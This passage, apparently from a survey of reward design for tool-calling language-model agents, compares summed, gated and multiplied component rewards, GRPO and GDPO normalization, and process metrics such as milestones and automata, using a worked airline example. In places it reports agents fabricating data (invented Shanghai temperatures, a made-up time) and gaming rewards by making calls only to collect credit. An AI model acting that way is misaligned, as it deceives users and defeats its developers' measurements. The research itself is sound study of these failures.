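With this reward, Qwen3-4B's overall score on version 4 of BFCL rose from 33.0% to 51.3%, and its multi-turn score from 19.4% to 33.3%. When it was trained with a judge that scored individual steps without the rubrics, it reached 44.6% and 28.6%, so well over half of the improvement was possible without them. Jiang and Ferraro also combined their method with FunRL, which trains models to make individual calls correctly. Llama 3.2 scored 25.2% with FunRL, 30.8% with the rubrics and 33.4% with both. Models therefore seem to learn somewhat different things from subgoal scores and call scores.

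### Scoring the run as a whole

A judge can also look at all the calls together. Li, Hu and Wang (2025) do this in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* for a WeChat agent that searches the web and runs code. They estimate that only about 1% of real questions have an answer that a program can verify, so they leave the answer out of the reward and ask a language model whether the agent's calls were enough to answer the question. The model scores the calls 0 or 1 several times, and the reward is the average score minus penalties for wrong calls and for repeating the previous call. A run in an invalid format gets −1. Run C would presumably score 0 each time and get seven penalties for repetition. A separate model, with no extra training, writes the answer from what the agent collected.

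One of their examples shows why this can work better than judging the answer. The user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up Beijing, makes up the figures for Shanghai, and gives a plausible answer. A judge that checked the answer marked it correct, but the judge that checked the calls detected the missing Shanghai search. Li and colleagues also had people label 925 runs as correct or incorrect. The judge that checked calls matched these labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the judge that checked answers.

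In training with proximal policy optimization, the completeness reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 855 factual questions to 51.6%, compared with 45.2% for a reward based on the answer. The share of runs with complete calls rose from 69.6% to 82.7%, but that is less impressive because the reward measures completeness. The completeness reward did almost as well on these questions with another algorithm, REINFORCE++ (50.3%), but reached only 47.4% with GRPO.

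The answer-based reward in this comparison came from an LLM judge that was not very reliable. Li and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for scoring the process when nobody can check the outcome. It is much weaker evidence for doing so in tasks like the flight change, where a program can compare the final database with a target.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, keep a check of the final answer and add a judge's score to it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Agent-RRM, to read a whole run and write an analysis, a critique and a score from 0 to 1, without seeing the correct answer. The agent's reward is

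reward = answer correctness + 0.3 × judge's score

If correctness is 0 or 1, a run with the wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, so it never outscores a run with the right one. The judge's score ranks runs within each group. This reward is safer than one that lets good intermediate steps make up for a wrong result, but it hardly decomposes the process, since the judge gives one number for the whole run.

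The added score raised accuracy on Bamboogle from 61.6% to 72.8%. On the text questions of GAIA, a test of general assistants, accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 36.9%, and it fell on the questions of medium difficulty. Training with the written critique helped more. In this version, the agent reads the critique and tries again, and GRPO compares the first and second attempts in one group. Accuracy reached 76.8% on Bamboogle and 43.7% on GAIA, although the agent received no critiques during testing. This version also used twice as many training runs per question, which may account for some of the difference.

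### How much the process should count

The best weight for the process reward varies widely between these experiments. Fan and colleagues found that weights from 0.2 to 0.4 on the judge's score worked about equally well and that performance dipped slightly at 0.5. They suspect that a higher weight makes the agent focus on intermediate steps at the expense of finishing the task. Li and colleagues got their best results with no reward for the answer. On the factual questions, the completeness reward alone reached 51.6%, an equal mix of completeness and answer rewards reached 47.6%, and the answer reward alone reached 45.2%. They think the two rewards overlap too much to balance easily.

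Jiang and Ferraro's results are far more sensitive to the weight given to subgoals. Their BFCL score was 51.3% when subgoals made up 30% of the reward, but 33.3% at a weight of 10%, 36.1% at 50% and 29.9% at 70%. The untrained model scored 33.0%, so a weight of 10% gained almost nothing and a weight of 70% lowered the score. The result at 10% is strange, because rewards based mostly on the final answer work well elsewhere. If they picked 30% because it gave the best test scores, 51.3% somewhat overstates how well the method works. A developer with a different task could not safely assume that 30% is the right weight.

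A low weight also limits the judge's influence less than it appears to. When every run in a group ends in the wrong answer, only the judge's scores differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the weight cancels out, just as the factor of 6 does in ToolRL when every response has the same format reward. The advantages are the same whether the judge's score counts for 10% or 70%. On tasks that the agent never completes, the judge's scores alone therefore determine the training signal, with no correct answers to offset the judge's mistakes.

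## The case for making some parts a condition for the others

Adding up component scores lets a good score on one part make up for a bad score on another, even when the first part is useless without the second. Correct arguments don't help if the tool does not exist, and making one fewer call doesn't help if the customer ends up on the wrong flight. Developers who take this view use gates, so that a component earns credit only when the parts it depends on are right.

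### Perfect arguments for a tool that does not exist

Suppose the airline agent calls `change_flight`, a tool it has made up, with the right booking identifier, flight and date. The formula that Qian and colleagues printed for ToolRL gives this call 0 points for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 3 for the values. The total is 4 points out of 5, the same as for run D's `update_booking` call, which has the wrong date. If correctly formatted, both calls earn a reward of 2.8, even though run D's call only needs the right date and a call to `change_flight` can never complete the task.

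The code seems stricter than the formula. Rhetee and yue-zeng-yue (2026), in *[algo] feat* added a ToolRL-style reward to verl, the open-source training software that Qian and colleagues used. Their code has switches for the same variants that Qian and colleagues tested, so it probably descends from the original. This version compares arguments only if the attempted call names the same tool as the reference call. `change_flight` therefore scores 0 out of 5, and its total reward is −2 rather than 2.8. The code also counts repeated tool names, so an agent that makes the correct update twice in one response earns 3.4, not the 4 that the formula gives. Feng and colleagues, who trained models with ToolRL's reward, likewise describe the credit for argument names as conditional on the right tool name.

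If Qian and colleagues trained with this code, the best-known additive reward already had a gate on the tool name. The disagreement is then mostly about what happens after the agent picks the right tool, and about components that ToolRL leaves out, such as efficiency and rule-following.

### Multiplying the scores

In *ToolRLA*, Liu multiplies three scores for the run as a whole:

correctness = tool names × coverage × argument accuracy

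The score for tool names is 0 if the agent made up a tool and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of required tools that the agent called. A program measures argument accuracy, from 0 to 1, by running the calls on a copy of the company's systems. If the update were the only required call and accuracy were the share of correct values, multiplying the three scores would give D's version 1 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 and `change_flight` 0 × 0 × 1 = 0.

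A product also penalizes runs that are mediocre throughout more than an average does. Three scores of 0.8 have an average of 0.8 but a product of 0.51. The penalty is small for using tools that exist but are wrong for the task, because this lowers only the coverage. Suppose the airline also had a `cancel_booking` tool. An agent that looked up the booking, read the fare rules and canceled the booking would have a coverage of 2/3, and could still get 0.67 for correctness.

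The full reward adds three more terms:

reward = format + correctness + efficiency + rule penalty

Format is 0 or 1. The rule penalty is −10 if a checker finds that the agent broke a rule and 0 otherwise. Efficiency depends on the number of calls compared with the fewest that the task needs:

efficiency = max(0, 1 − (calls made − fewest calls) / fewest calls)

The table applies this to the five runs, on the assumption that every run has the right format, the checker finds no broken rule, and E's rejected call does not lower its argument accuracy.

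| Run | Correctness | Efficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B: no fare check | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| C: repeated lookups | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| D: wrong date | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| E: recovered from an error | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

D earns more than E, although D put the customer on the wrong day and E completed the task. Multiplying the parts doesn't prevent this, because none of them depends on the final state. Run B scores below A only if the efficiency score is capped at 1. Liu gives that score a range of 0 to 1, but the printed formula has no upper limit. It gives 1.33 for two calls where three are needed, so without a cap B would gain in efficiency exactly what it lost in coverage and tie with A.

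The format term has a similar gap. Liu calls it a gate and writes that a run with a format error cannot be reinforced, but the formula only adds 0 for format when there is an error. A run could look up the booking, read the fare rules and then misspell a tool name as `change_flight`. It would fail the format check and get 0 for correctness, but still earn 1 for efficiency. Under GRPO, that could give it a positive advantage in a group of worse runs.

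### Product, sum, or pass and fail

Liu compared several rewards for the financial adviser's assistant, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 500 real queries.

| Training | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38% | 68% |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 21% | 82% |
| GRPO, correctness scores added | 22% | 80% |
| GRPO, correctness scores multiplied | 15% | 88% |
| Multiplied, without the efficiency term | 17% | 85% |
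| Multiplied, without the rule penalty | 15% | 87% |

Adding the correctness scores instead of multiplying them raised tool errors from 15% to 22% and lowered completion by 8 points. The multiplied scores beat a plain pass or fail by six points on both measures. The added scores did no better than pass or fail, since a gap of one or two points on 500 queries could easily be chance. The extra scoring code therefore had no benefit when the parts were summed, which supports developers who score only the outcome. On this evidence, a decomposition is worth having only if its parts are combined well.

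Other experiments are more favorable to summed rewards. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, ToolRL's reward beat a binary one by about three points on BFCL, averaged over five runs of each method. Liu gives only one figure per reward, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The test set is internal and cannot be released, and Liu is the paper's only author. Liu's results on public benchmarks are also good, but they don't include the additive version.

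Liu also gives no formula for the additive reward that was compared with the product. If it simply added the three scores, correctness could reach 3 instead of 1, which would shrink the relative weight of format, efficiency and the rule penalty. This change in balance might explain some of the 7-point difference. Liu attributes the difference to the additive reward letting the model compensate for wrong tools with good arguments. That is plausible, but testing it would require a breakdown of the additive model's errors. Liu gives a breakdown only for the finished system, where 39% of 200 failures involved wrong argument values, 26% a missing call and 9% a made-up tool.

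### A large penalty for breaking rules

The penalty of 10 is meant to put the rules above everything else. A run that breaks a rule but is otherwise perfect earns 3 − 10 = −7, less than any run that keeps the rules. Liu found that a penalty of 5 was too small and that 20 brought no further gain.

A penalty can deter only what the checker recognizes. Liu's checker searches the agent's text for forbidden statements, such as a promise of a guaranteed return, and then applies a small trained classifier. In one example, an adviser asks whether a client has made any large withdrawals. The agent reports a withdrawal of $500,000, speculates that the client is losing confidence in the market, and recommends monitoring her emotional state. The checker passed this response, although it broke the company's rules.

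To deal with such cases, Liu trained the model further on 2,038 pairs of responses that compliance officers had ranked. The finished system broke rules on 0.8% of queries, compared with 6.5% for the model trained on pass or fail and 6.2% for the one trained on added scores. Most of that improvement probably came from the ranked pairs rather than the penalty. For the airline, a penalty for skipping the fare check would need a checker that reads the tool calls, because B's messages might not show that the check was skipped.

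### Gates within a single call

MATCH, by Liu, Yin and colleagues, applies a sequence of gates to each tool call. A call with the right tool name earns 0.4. It earns another 0.3 if its argument names are exactly those of the reference call, and a final 0.3 if every value is also right. A call to any other tool earns nothing, whether the tool exists or not. If a step needs several calls, the reward is the average over the reference calls, plus a small term for format.

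This reward is coarser than ToolRL's. D's update earns 0.7, the same as an update with all three values wrong, because values earn credit only as a complete set. An update with no date earns 0.4. If a group consisted of one call with no date, one with a wrong date and two with several wrong values, the last three would get the same advantage, so the agent would not learn which of them was closest to correct.

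Even so, it gave the best results. The table shows accuracy after training on every task and after training on the tasks MATCH selected.

| Reward | API-Bank, all tasks | API-Bank, chosen tasks | BFCL, all tasks | BFCL, chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| ToolRL | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Gated | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

When training used all tasks, the gated reward beat ToolRL's by about two points on each benchmark. When it used chosen tasks, the advantage grew to nearly seven points on API-Bank and three on BFCL. One reason may be that MATCH uses the reward both to update the model and to estimate which tasks are hard. The BFCL scores for the binary reward with all tasks are identical to Feng and colleagues' figures in every category, to two decimal places. Liu, Yin and colleagues probably copied them, so the two papers are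 not independent evidence that a binary reward does worse.

The seven-point advantage may be partly luck. Nearly half of it comes from API-Bank's level 3, where MATCH scored 62.6% and the version with ToolRL's reward scored 47.3%. Every other altered version with a listed level 3 score also fell to between 35% and 47%, even when only the initial estimates of task difficulty changed. But the researchers also tried seven ways of dividing the credit between tool names, argument names and values, and all seven scored between 69.3% and 72.5% overall, compared with 65.3% for ToolRL's reward with the same task selection. An advantage of at least four points over the sum therefore seems fairly reliable for this model.

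It is less clear that the gate on tool names caused the gain. Liu, Yin and colleagues designed it to stop wrong tools from earning points for their arguments, but if they used ToolRL's code for the comparison, the baseline probably withheld those points already. A reward for the right tool name alone reached only 64.2%. Adding credit for argument names, given only when they matched exactly, raised this to 69.5%, and the full reward reached 72.2%. Scoring arguments more strictly may therefore explain more of the gain than denying points to wrong tools. That is hard to reconcile with Qian and colleagues' experiments, in which stricter matching lowered accuracy for all three models. Their models were smaller, however, and MATCH's lead over ToolRL was also small for the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (0.7 and 1.2 points). It was 6.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so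 size doesn't fully explain the difference.

Feng and colleagues order the components similarly, but by changing the weights instead of adding more gates. They noticed that a model that names the right tool usually gets the argument names right too, while correct values take longer to learn. They therefore give extra weight to format at first, then to tool and argument names, and finally to values. This schedule and their task selection method together raised BFCL accuracy by 3.29 points over ToolRL. Under their reward, a call to the right tool earns credit for each correct value even if another value is wrong, whereas MATCH gives credit for values only when all of them are right.

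### Normalizing each component separately

Whether developers add or multiply the reward components, GRPO usually receives one number per run. NVIDIA's training software documentation page, *multi reward verification*, describes a weighted sum as the common choice. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO then discards part of what the components measured.

Suppose each group has two runs, and a run's reward is the sum of two components, each worth 0 or 1, such as reading the fare rules and leaving the right final state. In one group, the first run achieves neither and the second achieves one, so the rewards are (0, 1). In another group, the first run achieves neither and the second achieves both, so the rewards are (0, 2). GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 for (0, 1)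 and both 1 for (0, 2), so the advantages are −1 and +1 in each group. GRPO therefore reinforces a run that achieves both components no more strongly than a run that achieves one.

GDPO normalizes each component within the group before adding them up:

advantage = normalized component 1 + normalized component 2 + …

For (0, 1), only one component differs between the runs, so it alone contributes, and the advantages are −1 and +1. For (0, 2), both components contribute, and the advantages are −2 and +2. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of tasks so they don't grow with the number of components.

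The researchers also argue that GDPO can learn from groups in which every run has the same total. In their example, three runs score (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other. But the normalized scores are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. This always happens with two pass/fail components and equal totals, so a developer would have to weight the components differently to get any signal.

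Separate normalization matters more when one component has a much larger range than the others, as Liu's rule penalty does. Suppose a checker subtracts 10 because B skipped the fare check. The table compares the two methods on the five runs, before GDPO's final rescaling.

| Run | Reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | 3 | +0.63 | +2.15 |
| B: no fare check, penalized | −7.33 | −1.98 | −1.69 |
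| C: repeated lookups | 1.33 | +0.21 | −3.11 |
| D: wrong date | 2.8 | +0.58 | +1.35 |
| E: recovered from an error | 2.67 | +0.55 | +1.30 |

Under GRPO, B's penalty dominates the average and the standard deviation, so the other runs look almost equally good and training slightly reinforces C's pointless lookups. GDPO discourages C strongly, but it discourages B less, because dividing the rule component by its own standard deviation cancels the factor of 10. A penalty of 1 would have the same effect. To put the rules first under GDPO, a developer has to apply a weight after the normalization. With a weight of 3 on the rule component, B's advantage would be −5.69 and C's −2.11.

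Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on ToolRL's data and rewards, with format and correctness as the two components. They trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results on BFCL. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of responses in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and the share in the correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%. These gains are modest, but five training runs make them more credible than most results in this area. Rhetee and yue-zeng-yue repeated the training on the smaller model and got reward curves largely matching the paper's.

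A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The groups (0, 1) and (0, 2) then get advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. The smaller model trained this way learned to make correct calls, but 0% of its responses were correctly formatted. One possible reason is that correctness in ToolRL's reward ranges over 6 points and format over only 1. GDPO puts the two on the same scale, which may partly explain why it does better. The difference in scale can't be the full explanation, since Qian and colleagues' models did worse when the range of the correctness reward was narrowed to −1 to 1.

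### Lowering a weight or adding a condition

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that giving more weight to the more important component, the usual way to prioritize it, often has little effect when the other component is much easier to satisfy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is easier than getting them right. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached a nearly full score for length within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell.

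They then lowered the weight on length from 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Groups without a correct answer probably explain much of why the smaller reductions had little effect. In those groups, only the length reward differs between runs, so its weight cancels out under GRPO. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing, so the weight still has an effect, but such a group teaches the model only to write less.

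Conditioning the easy reward on the hard one removes that pressure. The model gets the point for length only if its answer is correct, so a group of wrong answers earns nothing for being short. This raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO, though with GRPO it did not improve accuracy on any of the other four mathematics tests. Once the condition was in place, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily loosened the length limit, as a developer would expect.

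Conditioning the reward also made more answers exceed the length limit. On AIME, the share rose from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO. A developer who needs a strict limit might prefer the unconditioned reward. The researchers did not test conditioned rewards on tool calling, but the same problem could arise there, because skipping a check to save calls is easier than finding the right flight. If efficiency counts only when the final state is correct, an agent gains nothing by giving up early.

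### What gates cost

Every gate brings back some of the reward sparsity that component scores were meant to fix. If an agent rarely picks the right tool, many groups contain no attempt that passes a gate on the tool name. The arguments in those groups then have no effect on training, however much they differ.

How often a group contains only zeros depends on what the agent can already do. When Liu's GRPO training began, 45% of runs earned some credit for correctness, and by the end 78% did. If every query had the same 45% chance, fewer than 1% of eight-run groups would contain only zeros. Hard queries must have produced such groups more often, but most groups still had differing rewards to compare. The model had first learned by imitation from 4,200 successful runs, and a developer who skipped that stage might find the same product of rewards far too strict.

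The order of the conditions matters too. MATCH puts the tool name first, which models learn early, and the argument values last, so an agent can earn some reward almost from the beginning. Liu, Dong and colleagues put the hard part first, so the easy part earns nothing until the agent can solve the problem. That order suits a component like length, where credit in failed runs does harm, but it would suit argument names less well, because an agent has to learn them before it can succeed.

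Multiplication also makes the reward more vulnerable to faults in the scoring program. Liu's program once gave every run 0 for argument accuracy for two days because a field in one of the company's systems had been renamed. When the components are multiplied, a fault like this sets the whole correctness score to 0, while a sum would still include the scores for tool names and coverage.

None of the gates in these experiments would have stopped run D from earning most of the available credit. A developer could prevent this by making the correct final state a condition too. For example, a run that reaches the correct final state might earn 1 point, plus up to 1 more for efficiency if the agent also read the fare rules. A would then earn 2, E 1.67, B 1, and C and D 0, which is about how the airline would rank them. But on a task that the agent never completes, every run would earn 0, and the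 group would be as useless for training as it is under an outcome reward.

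## The case for measuring the process without rewarding it

A developer can detect skipped fare checks without rewarding the agent for checking fares. The agent can train on the outcome alone, while the developer scores its tool calls separately to find out what it has learned. Researchers who favor this arrangement argue that a component score is most informative when the agent has not trained to raise it.

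If only the final booking is rewarded, the agent has little reason to call `get_fare_rules` except to use the answer, so the call is fairly good evidence of a fare check. If the developer adds 0.2 to the reward of every run that contains the call, the agent can get the 0.2 by making the call and ignoring the output. The share of runs with the call might then rise from 60%, as in the five runs, to 100%, while the agent moves just as many bookings that it should have left alone. The developer would have lost a useful measurement without improving the agent's behavior. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

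A developer who sees that many runs skip the fare check still has to fix the fault, for example by adding training tasks in which the fare forbids the change. The component score then shows whether the new tasks worked. An improvement would be believable because training never rewarded the call itself.

One drawback of keeping the scores out of the reward is that the agent still learns nothing from groups in which every run fails. Keeping them out also never fully prevents optimizing for them. A developer who trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the best component scores is still optimizing those scores, though with ten tries rather than hundreds of updates.

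### Explaining decisions by splitting the reward

The idea of splitting a reward to understand an agent comes from earlier research on agents in small simulated worlds. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that choose actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, but that number doesn't show why the action ranks highest.

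Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore divide the reward into components and learn a Q-value for each. The components add up to the original reward, and their Q-values add up to the original Q-value:

Q(state, action) = Q₁(state, action) + Q₂(state, action) + …

The agent still maximizes the total. Suppose an airline agent of this kind has looked up the booking and must choose between updating it immediately and reading the fare rules first. Its Q-values might look like these invented ones.

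| Component | Update now | Read the fare rules first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct booking | 9.0 | 9.2 | −0.2 |
| Broken rules | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Cost of calls | −1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Customer's waiting time | −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Total | 7.2 | 6.3 | +0.9 |

The totals show only that the agent prefers to update now. The last column, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation, shows that it does so to save a call and some time, at a small risk of breaking a rule. When there are many components, a developer may want a shorter explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 0.5, and the advantage from saving a call is enough to outweigh them. The explanation also lists the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in that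 set is necessary, which here is the risk of breaking a rule. A developer who saw this might reduce the penalty for calls.

The component values are useful only if they describe what the agent will do. An older method learned each one as if the agent would pursue that component alone. In a grid world with gold and treasure, an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Each component's value was learned as if the agent would later collect that reward, so waiting appeared to lead to both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component using the next action the agent would choose based on the total value. They proved that the component values then converge to the correct ones, at least in problems small enough to store every value in a table.

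The decomposition revealed faults that the totals would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, the designers had added small rewards for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad, to help the agent learn. These extra rewards determined almost all of the trained agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. With the older method, some components that could only be penalties had large positive values, which Juozapaitis and colleagues traced to the numerical optimizer.

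A component can also have a large value without affecting any decision, if its value is about the same whatever the agent does. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures influence, which is how much the direction of the next policy update would change without a given component. In one run, a simulated two-legged robot stopped at an obstacle. Until then the reward for moving forward had mostly guided it, but at the obstacle the penalty for falling had the most influence. The robot was standing still to avoid the risk of falling, which suggested to the researchers that it needed more exploration in training.

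This kind of measurement can affect the agent, because one network has to predict many values instead of one. The simplest version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method performed significantly worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight environments, and the method needed two corrections to match it. Developers can also split a reward after training. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites the reward code of a trained water-tank controller to return a separate number for each objective.

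This work supports using components for diagnosis, but it doesn't test the claim that unrewarded scores stay informative, because every component in these experiments was part of the reward the agent trained on. The method also needs Q-values, which GRPO does not learn. For language-model agents, researchers usually score the finished run instead, and they need a standard to score it against.

### Comparing runs with a reference

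One way to measure the process is to compare it with an annotated solution. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) divides tool use into six skills: planning, reasoning, retrieval (picking the tool), understanding (filling in its arguments), following format instructions, and reviewing the tool's output. The planning test compares the set of tools in the agent's plan with a reference set, and the reasoning test compares the agent's next call at each step with the expected one (*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, 2025). The benchmark has 23,305 test cases and averages 5.8 calls per query (*Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph*, 2025).

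Separate scores can show that an agent is better at one part of tool use than another. In *ToLeaP* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.6 out of 100 for retrieval (picking tools) but only 46.5 for understanding (filling in arguments) when it answered in plain text. The 3-billion-parameter version scored lower for retrieval, at 88.4, but higher for understanding, at 52.5.

The names of the skills can mislead, though. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, instead of plain text, its retrieval score fell from 93.6 to 62.5, while its score for following format instructions rose from 66.6 to 98.7. A developer who read the retrieval score as a measure of picking tools alone would miss that the answer format changed it by about 30 points.

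Scoring against a reference also penalizes valid alternatives, which is the main objection to scoring steps among defenders of outcome rewards. The objection is weaker for a metric than for a reward, because a low score on an unusual but correct run means someone spends a few minutes reading it, whereas a low reward teaches the agent not to do it again. If many runs differ from the reference in valid ways, however, the average score becomes hard to interpret.

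### Milestones and forbidden events

The alternative is to write down conditions that any good run must meet and leave the rest unspecified. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulated phone assistant with 34 tools and 1,032 test scenarios. It defines milestones, events that must happen, and minefields, events that must not.

In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The agent has to turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order. It then has to call the messaging tool with the right arguments, and the message has to appear in the database. Each milestone gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely some point in the run matches it. A program tries every way of matching milestones to points in the run that respects the required order, and keeps the highest average. The final score is

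score = milestone average, or 0 if the run matches a minefield at all

A minefield is therefore a gate, used here in a metric rather than a reward. In one test, the agent had no tool for finding the current time, so it could not complete the task. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences. That call was a minefield, so the run scored 0.

For the flight change, a developer could define three milestones: looking up the booking, reading the fare rules, and making the correct update. Runs A and E would score 1, because extra calls don't affect the score. Run C would score 0.33. Run B would score 0.67 because it skipped the fare check, and so would run D if the date had to match exactly. Although B and D would have the same score, the list of missed milestones would show that one took a shortcut and the other entered a wrong date. Lu and colleagues also use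 milestones to diagnose failures. In one failed run, GPT-4o ran out of turns, and the milestones showed that it had turned on the necessary phone settings and requested its location. The researchers concluded that it needed to deal with such settings in fewer turns.

The scores for impossible tasks are harder to interpret. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.8 out of 100 on them but 29.8 overall, while GPT-4o scored 42.0 on them and 73.0 overall. The Mistral model often failed to call tools at all, so it rarely hit a minefield. Lu and colleagues call this a side effect rather than a good result. Any score for avoiding forbidden actions has this problem unless a developer reads it together with a score for completing tasks.

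Milestones also take a lot of expert work. Two experts wrote and checked the scenarios, and Lu and colleagues say the intermediate milestones took deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions. A condition that nobody thought to write has no effect on the score, so run B would get a perfect score if there were no milestone for the fare check.

### Automata of valid paths

*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) combines the two approaches by describing all the valid paths at once. It represents each task as a finite automaton, which is a set of states connected by the actions allowed in each. For the flight change, the states could be "nothing known", "booking known", "fare rules known" and "finished". Looking up the booking leads from the first to the second, reading the fare rules leads to the third, and the correct update leads to the last. Repeating a lookup is allowed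 but doesn't change the state. Any call that the automaton doesn't allow in the current state counts as harmful. It also leaves the state unchanged, so a later correct call can still make progress.

Before scoring a run, a program removes the calls that were allowed but changed nothing. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the remaining calls into a "golden" path, meaning one with no wasted or harmful calls. If that count is d, and the two paths have m and n calls, then

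path correctness = 1 − 2d / (m + n + d)

If there are several golden paths, the closest one counts. A second metric averages path correctness with a score for the order of the matching calls. The harmful-call rate is the share of the remaining calls that were harmful. Prefix criticality is similar but gives earlier calls more weight, and a score of 1 means no harmful calls. Efficiency is the length of a golden path divided by the number of calls the agent made. The table applies four of these metrics to the five runs. For prefix criticality, each call counts half as much as the one before it.

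| Run | Path correctness | Harmful-call rate | Prefix criticality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: no fare check | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |
| C: repeated lookups | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| D: wrong date | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1 |
| E: recovered from an error | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Each run has a different profile, and each fault is recognizable in it. Run B's update is harmful because it came before the fare check, while run C has no recorded errors but poor efficiency. Run B has no efficiency score because it made fewer calls than the shortest golden path.

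The individual numbers are less sensible. Prefix criticality is lowest for run E, even though its rejected call changed nothing, and much higher for run D, which put the customer on the wrong day. Michelakis and colleagues weight early mistakes more because these can spoil later steps, but E's mistake did not. Here "harmful" means only that the automaton had no transition for the call.

They tested eight models in 14 simulated worlds, including a farm rover, a robotic arm and a legal compliance office, and compared their metrics with two tests from BFCL. In the compliance tasks, every run that counted passed BFCL's check of the final state, but average path correctness was only 0.41. In one such task, the agent had to check whether a policy was part of the terms of service before enforcing it. It enforced the policy without checking, as in run B, and the final state was still correct.

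That contrast is weaker than it looks. Only 43.6% of the compliance runs passed BFCL's other test, which checks whether the run contains the necessary calls, so a developer who used both tests would already have known that something was wrong, though not where. Path correctness also depends heavily on which paths count as valid. When Michelakis and colleagues added repaired versions of each agent's own path to the reference set, the score for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.46 to 0.65.

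### Prefix executability

All of these standards require someone to annotate each task. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that work by using the software's own rules. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any values it refers to are available, and the current state allows it. A prefix is the first k calls of a run, and it is executable if all k calls are. A program checks this by replaying the calls in order. It uses no LLM judge or reference path, so an unusual but valid route gets full credit.

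The first-error depth F is the position of the first call that is not executable. If a run of T calls has no such call, F is T + 1. The other metrics follow from F, T and whether the run succeeded:

- The survival curve gives, for each k, the share of all runs with F > k. These are the runs that made at least k calls and had no invalid call among the first k.
- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs in which every call was executable (F = T + 1).
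- The normalized area is the average of (F − 1) / T, the fraction of each run that came before its first invalid call.
- The recovery rate is the share of successes among runs with at least one invalid call.

For the five runs, the values are as follows.

| Run | Calls (T) | First-error depth (F) | (F − 1) / T | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | 3 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| B: no fare check | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
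| C: repeated lookups | 8 | 9 | 1 | No |
| D: wrong date | 3 | 4 | 1 | No |
| E: recovered from an error | 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Four of the five runs are fully executable, so the trajectory executability rate is 0.8. The normalized area is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5, which is also 0.8. The only run with an invalid call succeeded, so the recovery rate is 1.

The survival curve is 0.8 at one and two calls, 0.6 at three, and 0.2 from four to eight. It falls after two calls because runs end, not because of new errors. To separate the two effects, Rezaeian and colleagues also compute the same share among only the runs that made at least k calls. That share is 4/5 at one and two calls, 3/4 at three, 1/2 at four, and 1 from five onward, where only run C is left.

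These metrics also split the success rate into two parts. Let q be the share of fully executable runs, s the success rate among them, and r the recovery rate. Then

success rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r

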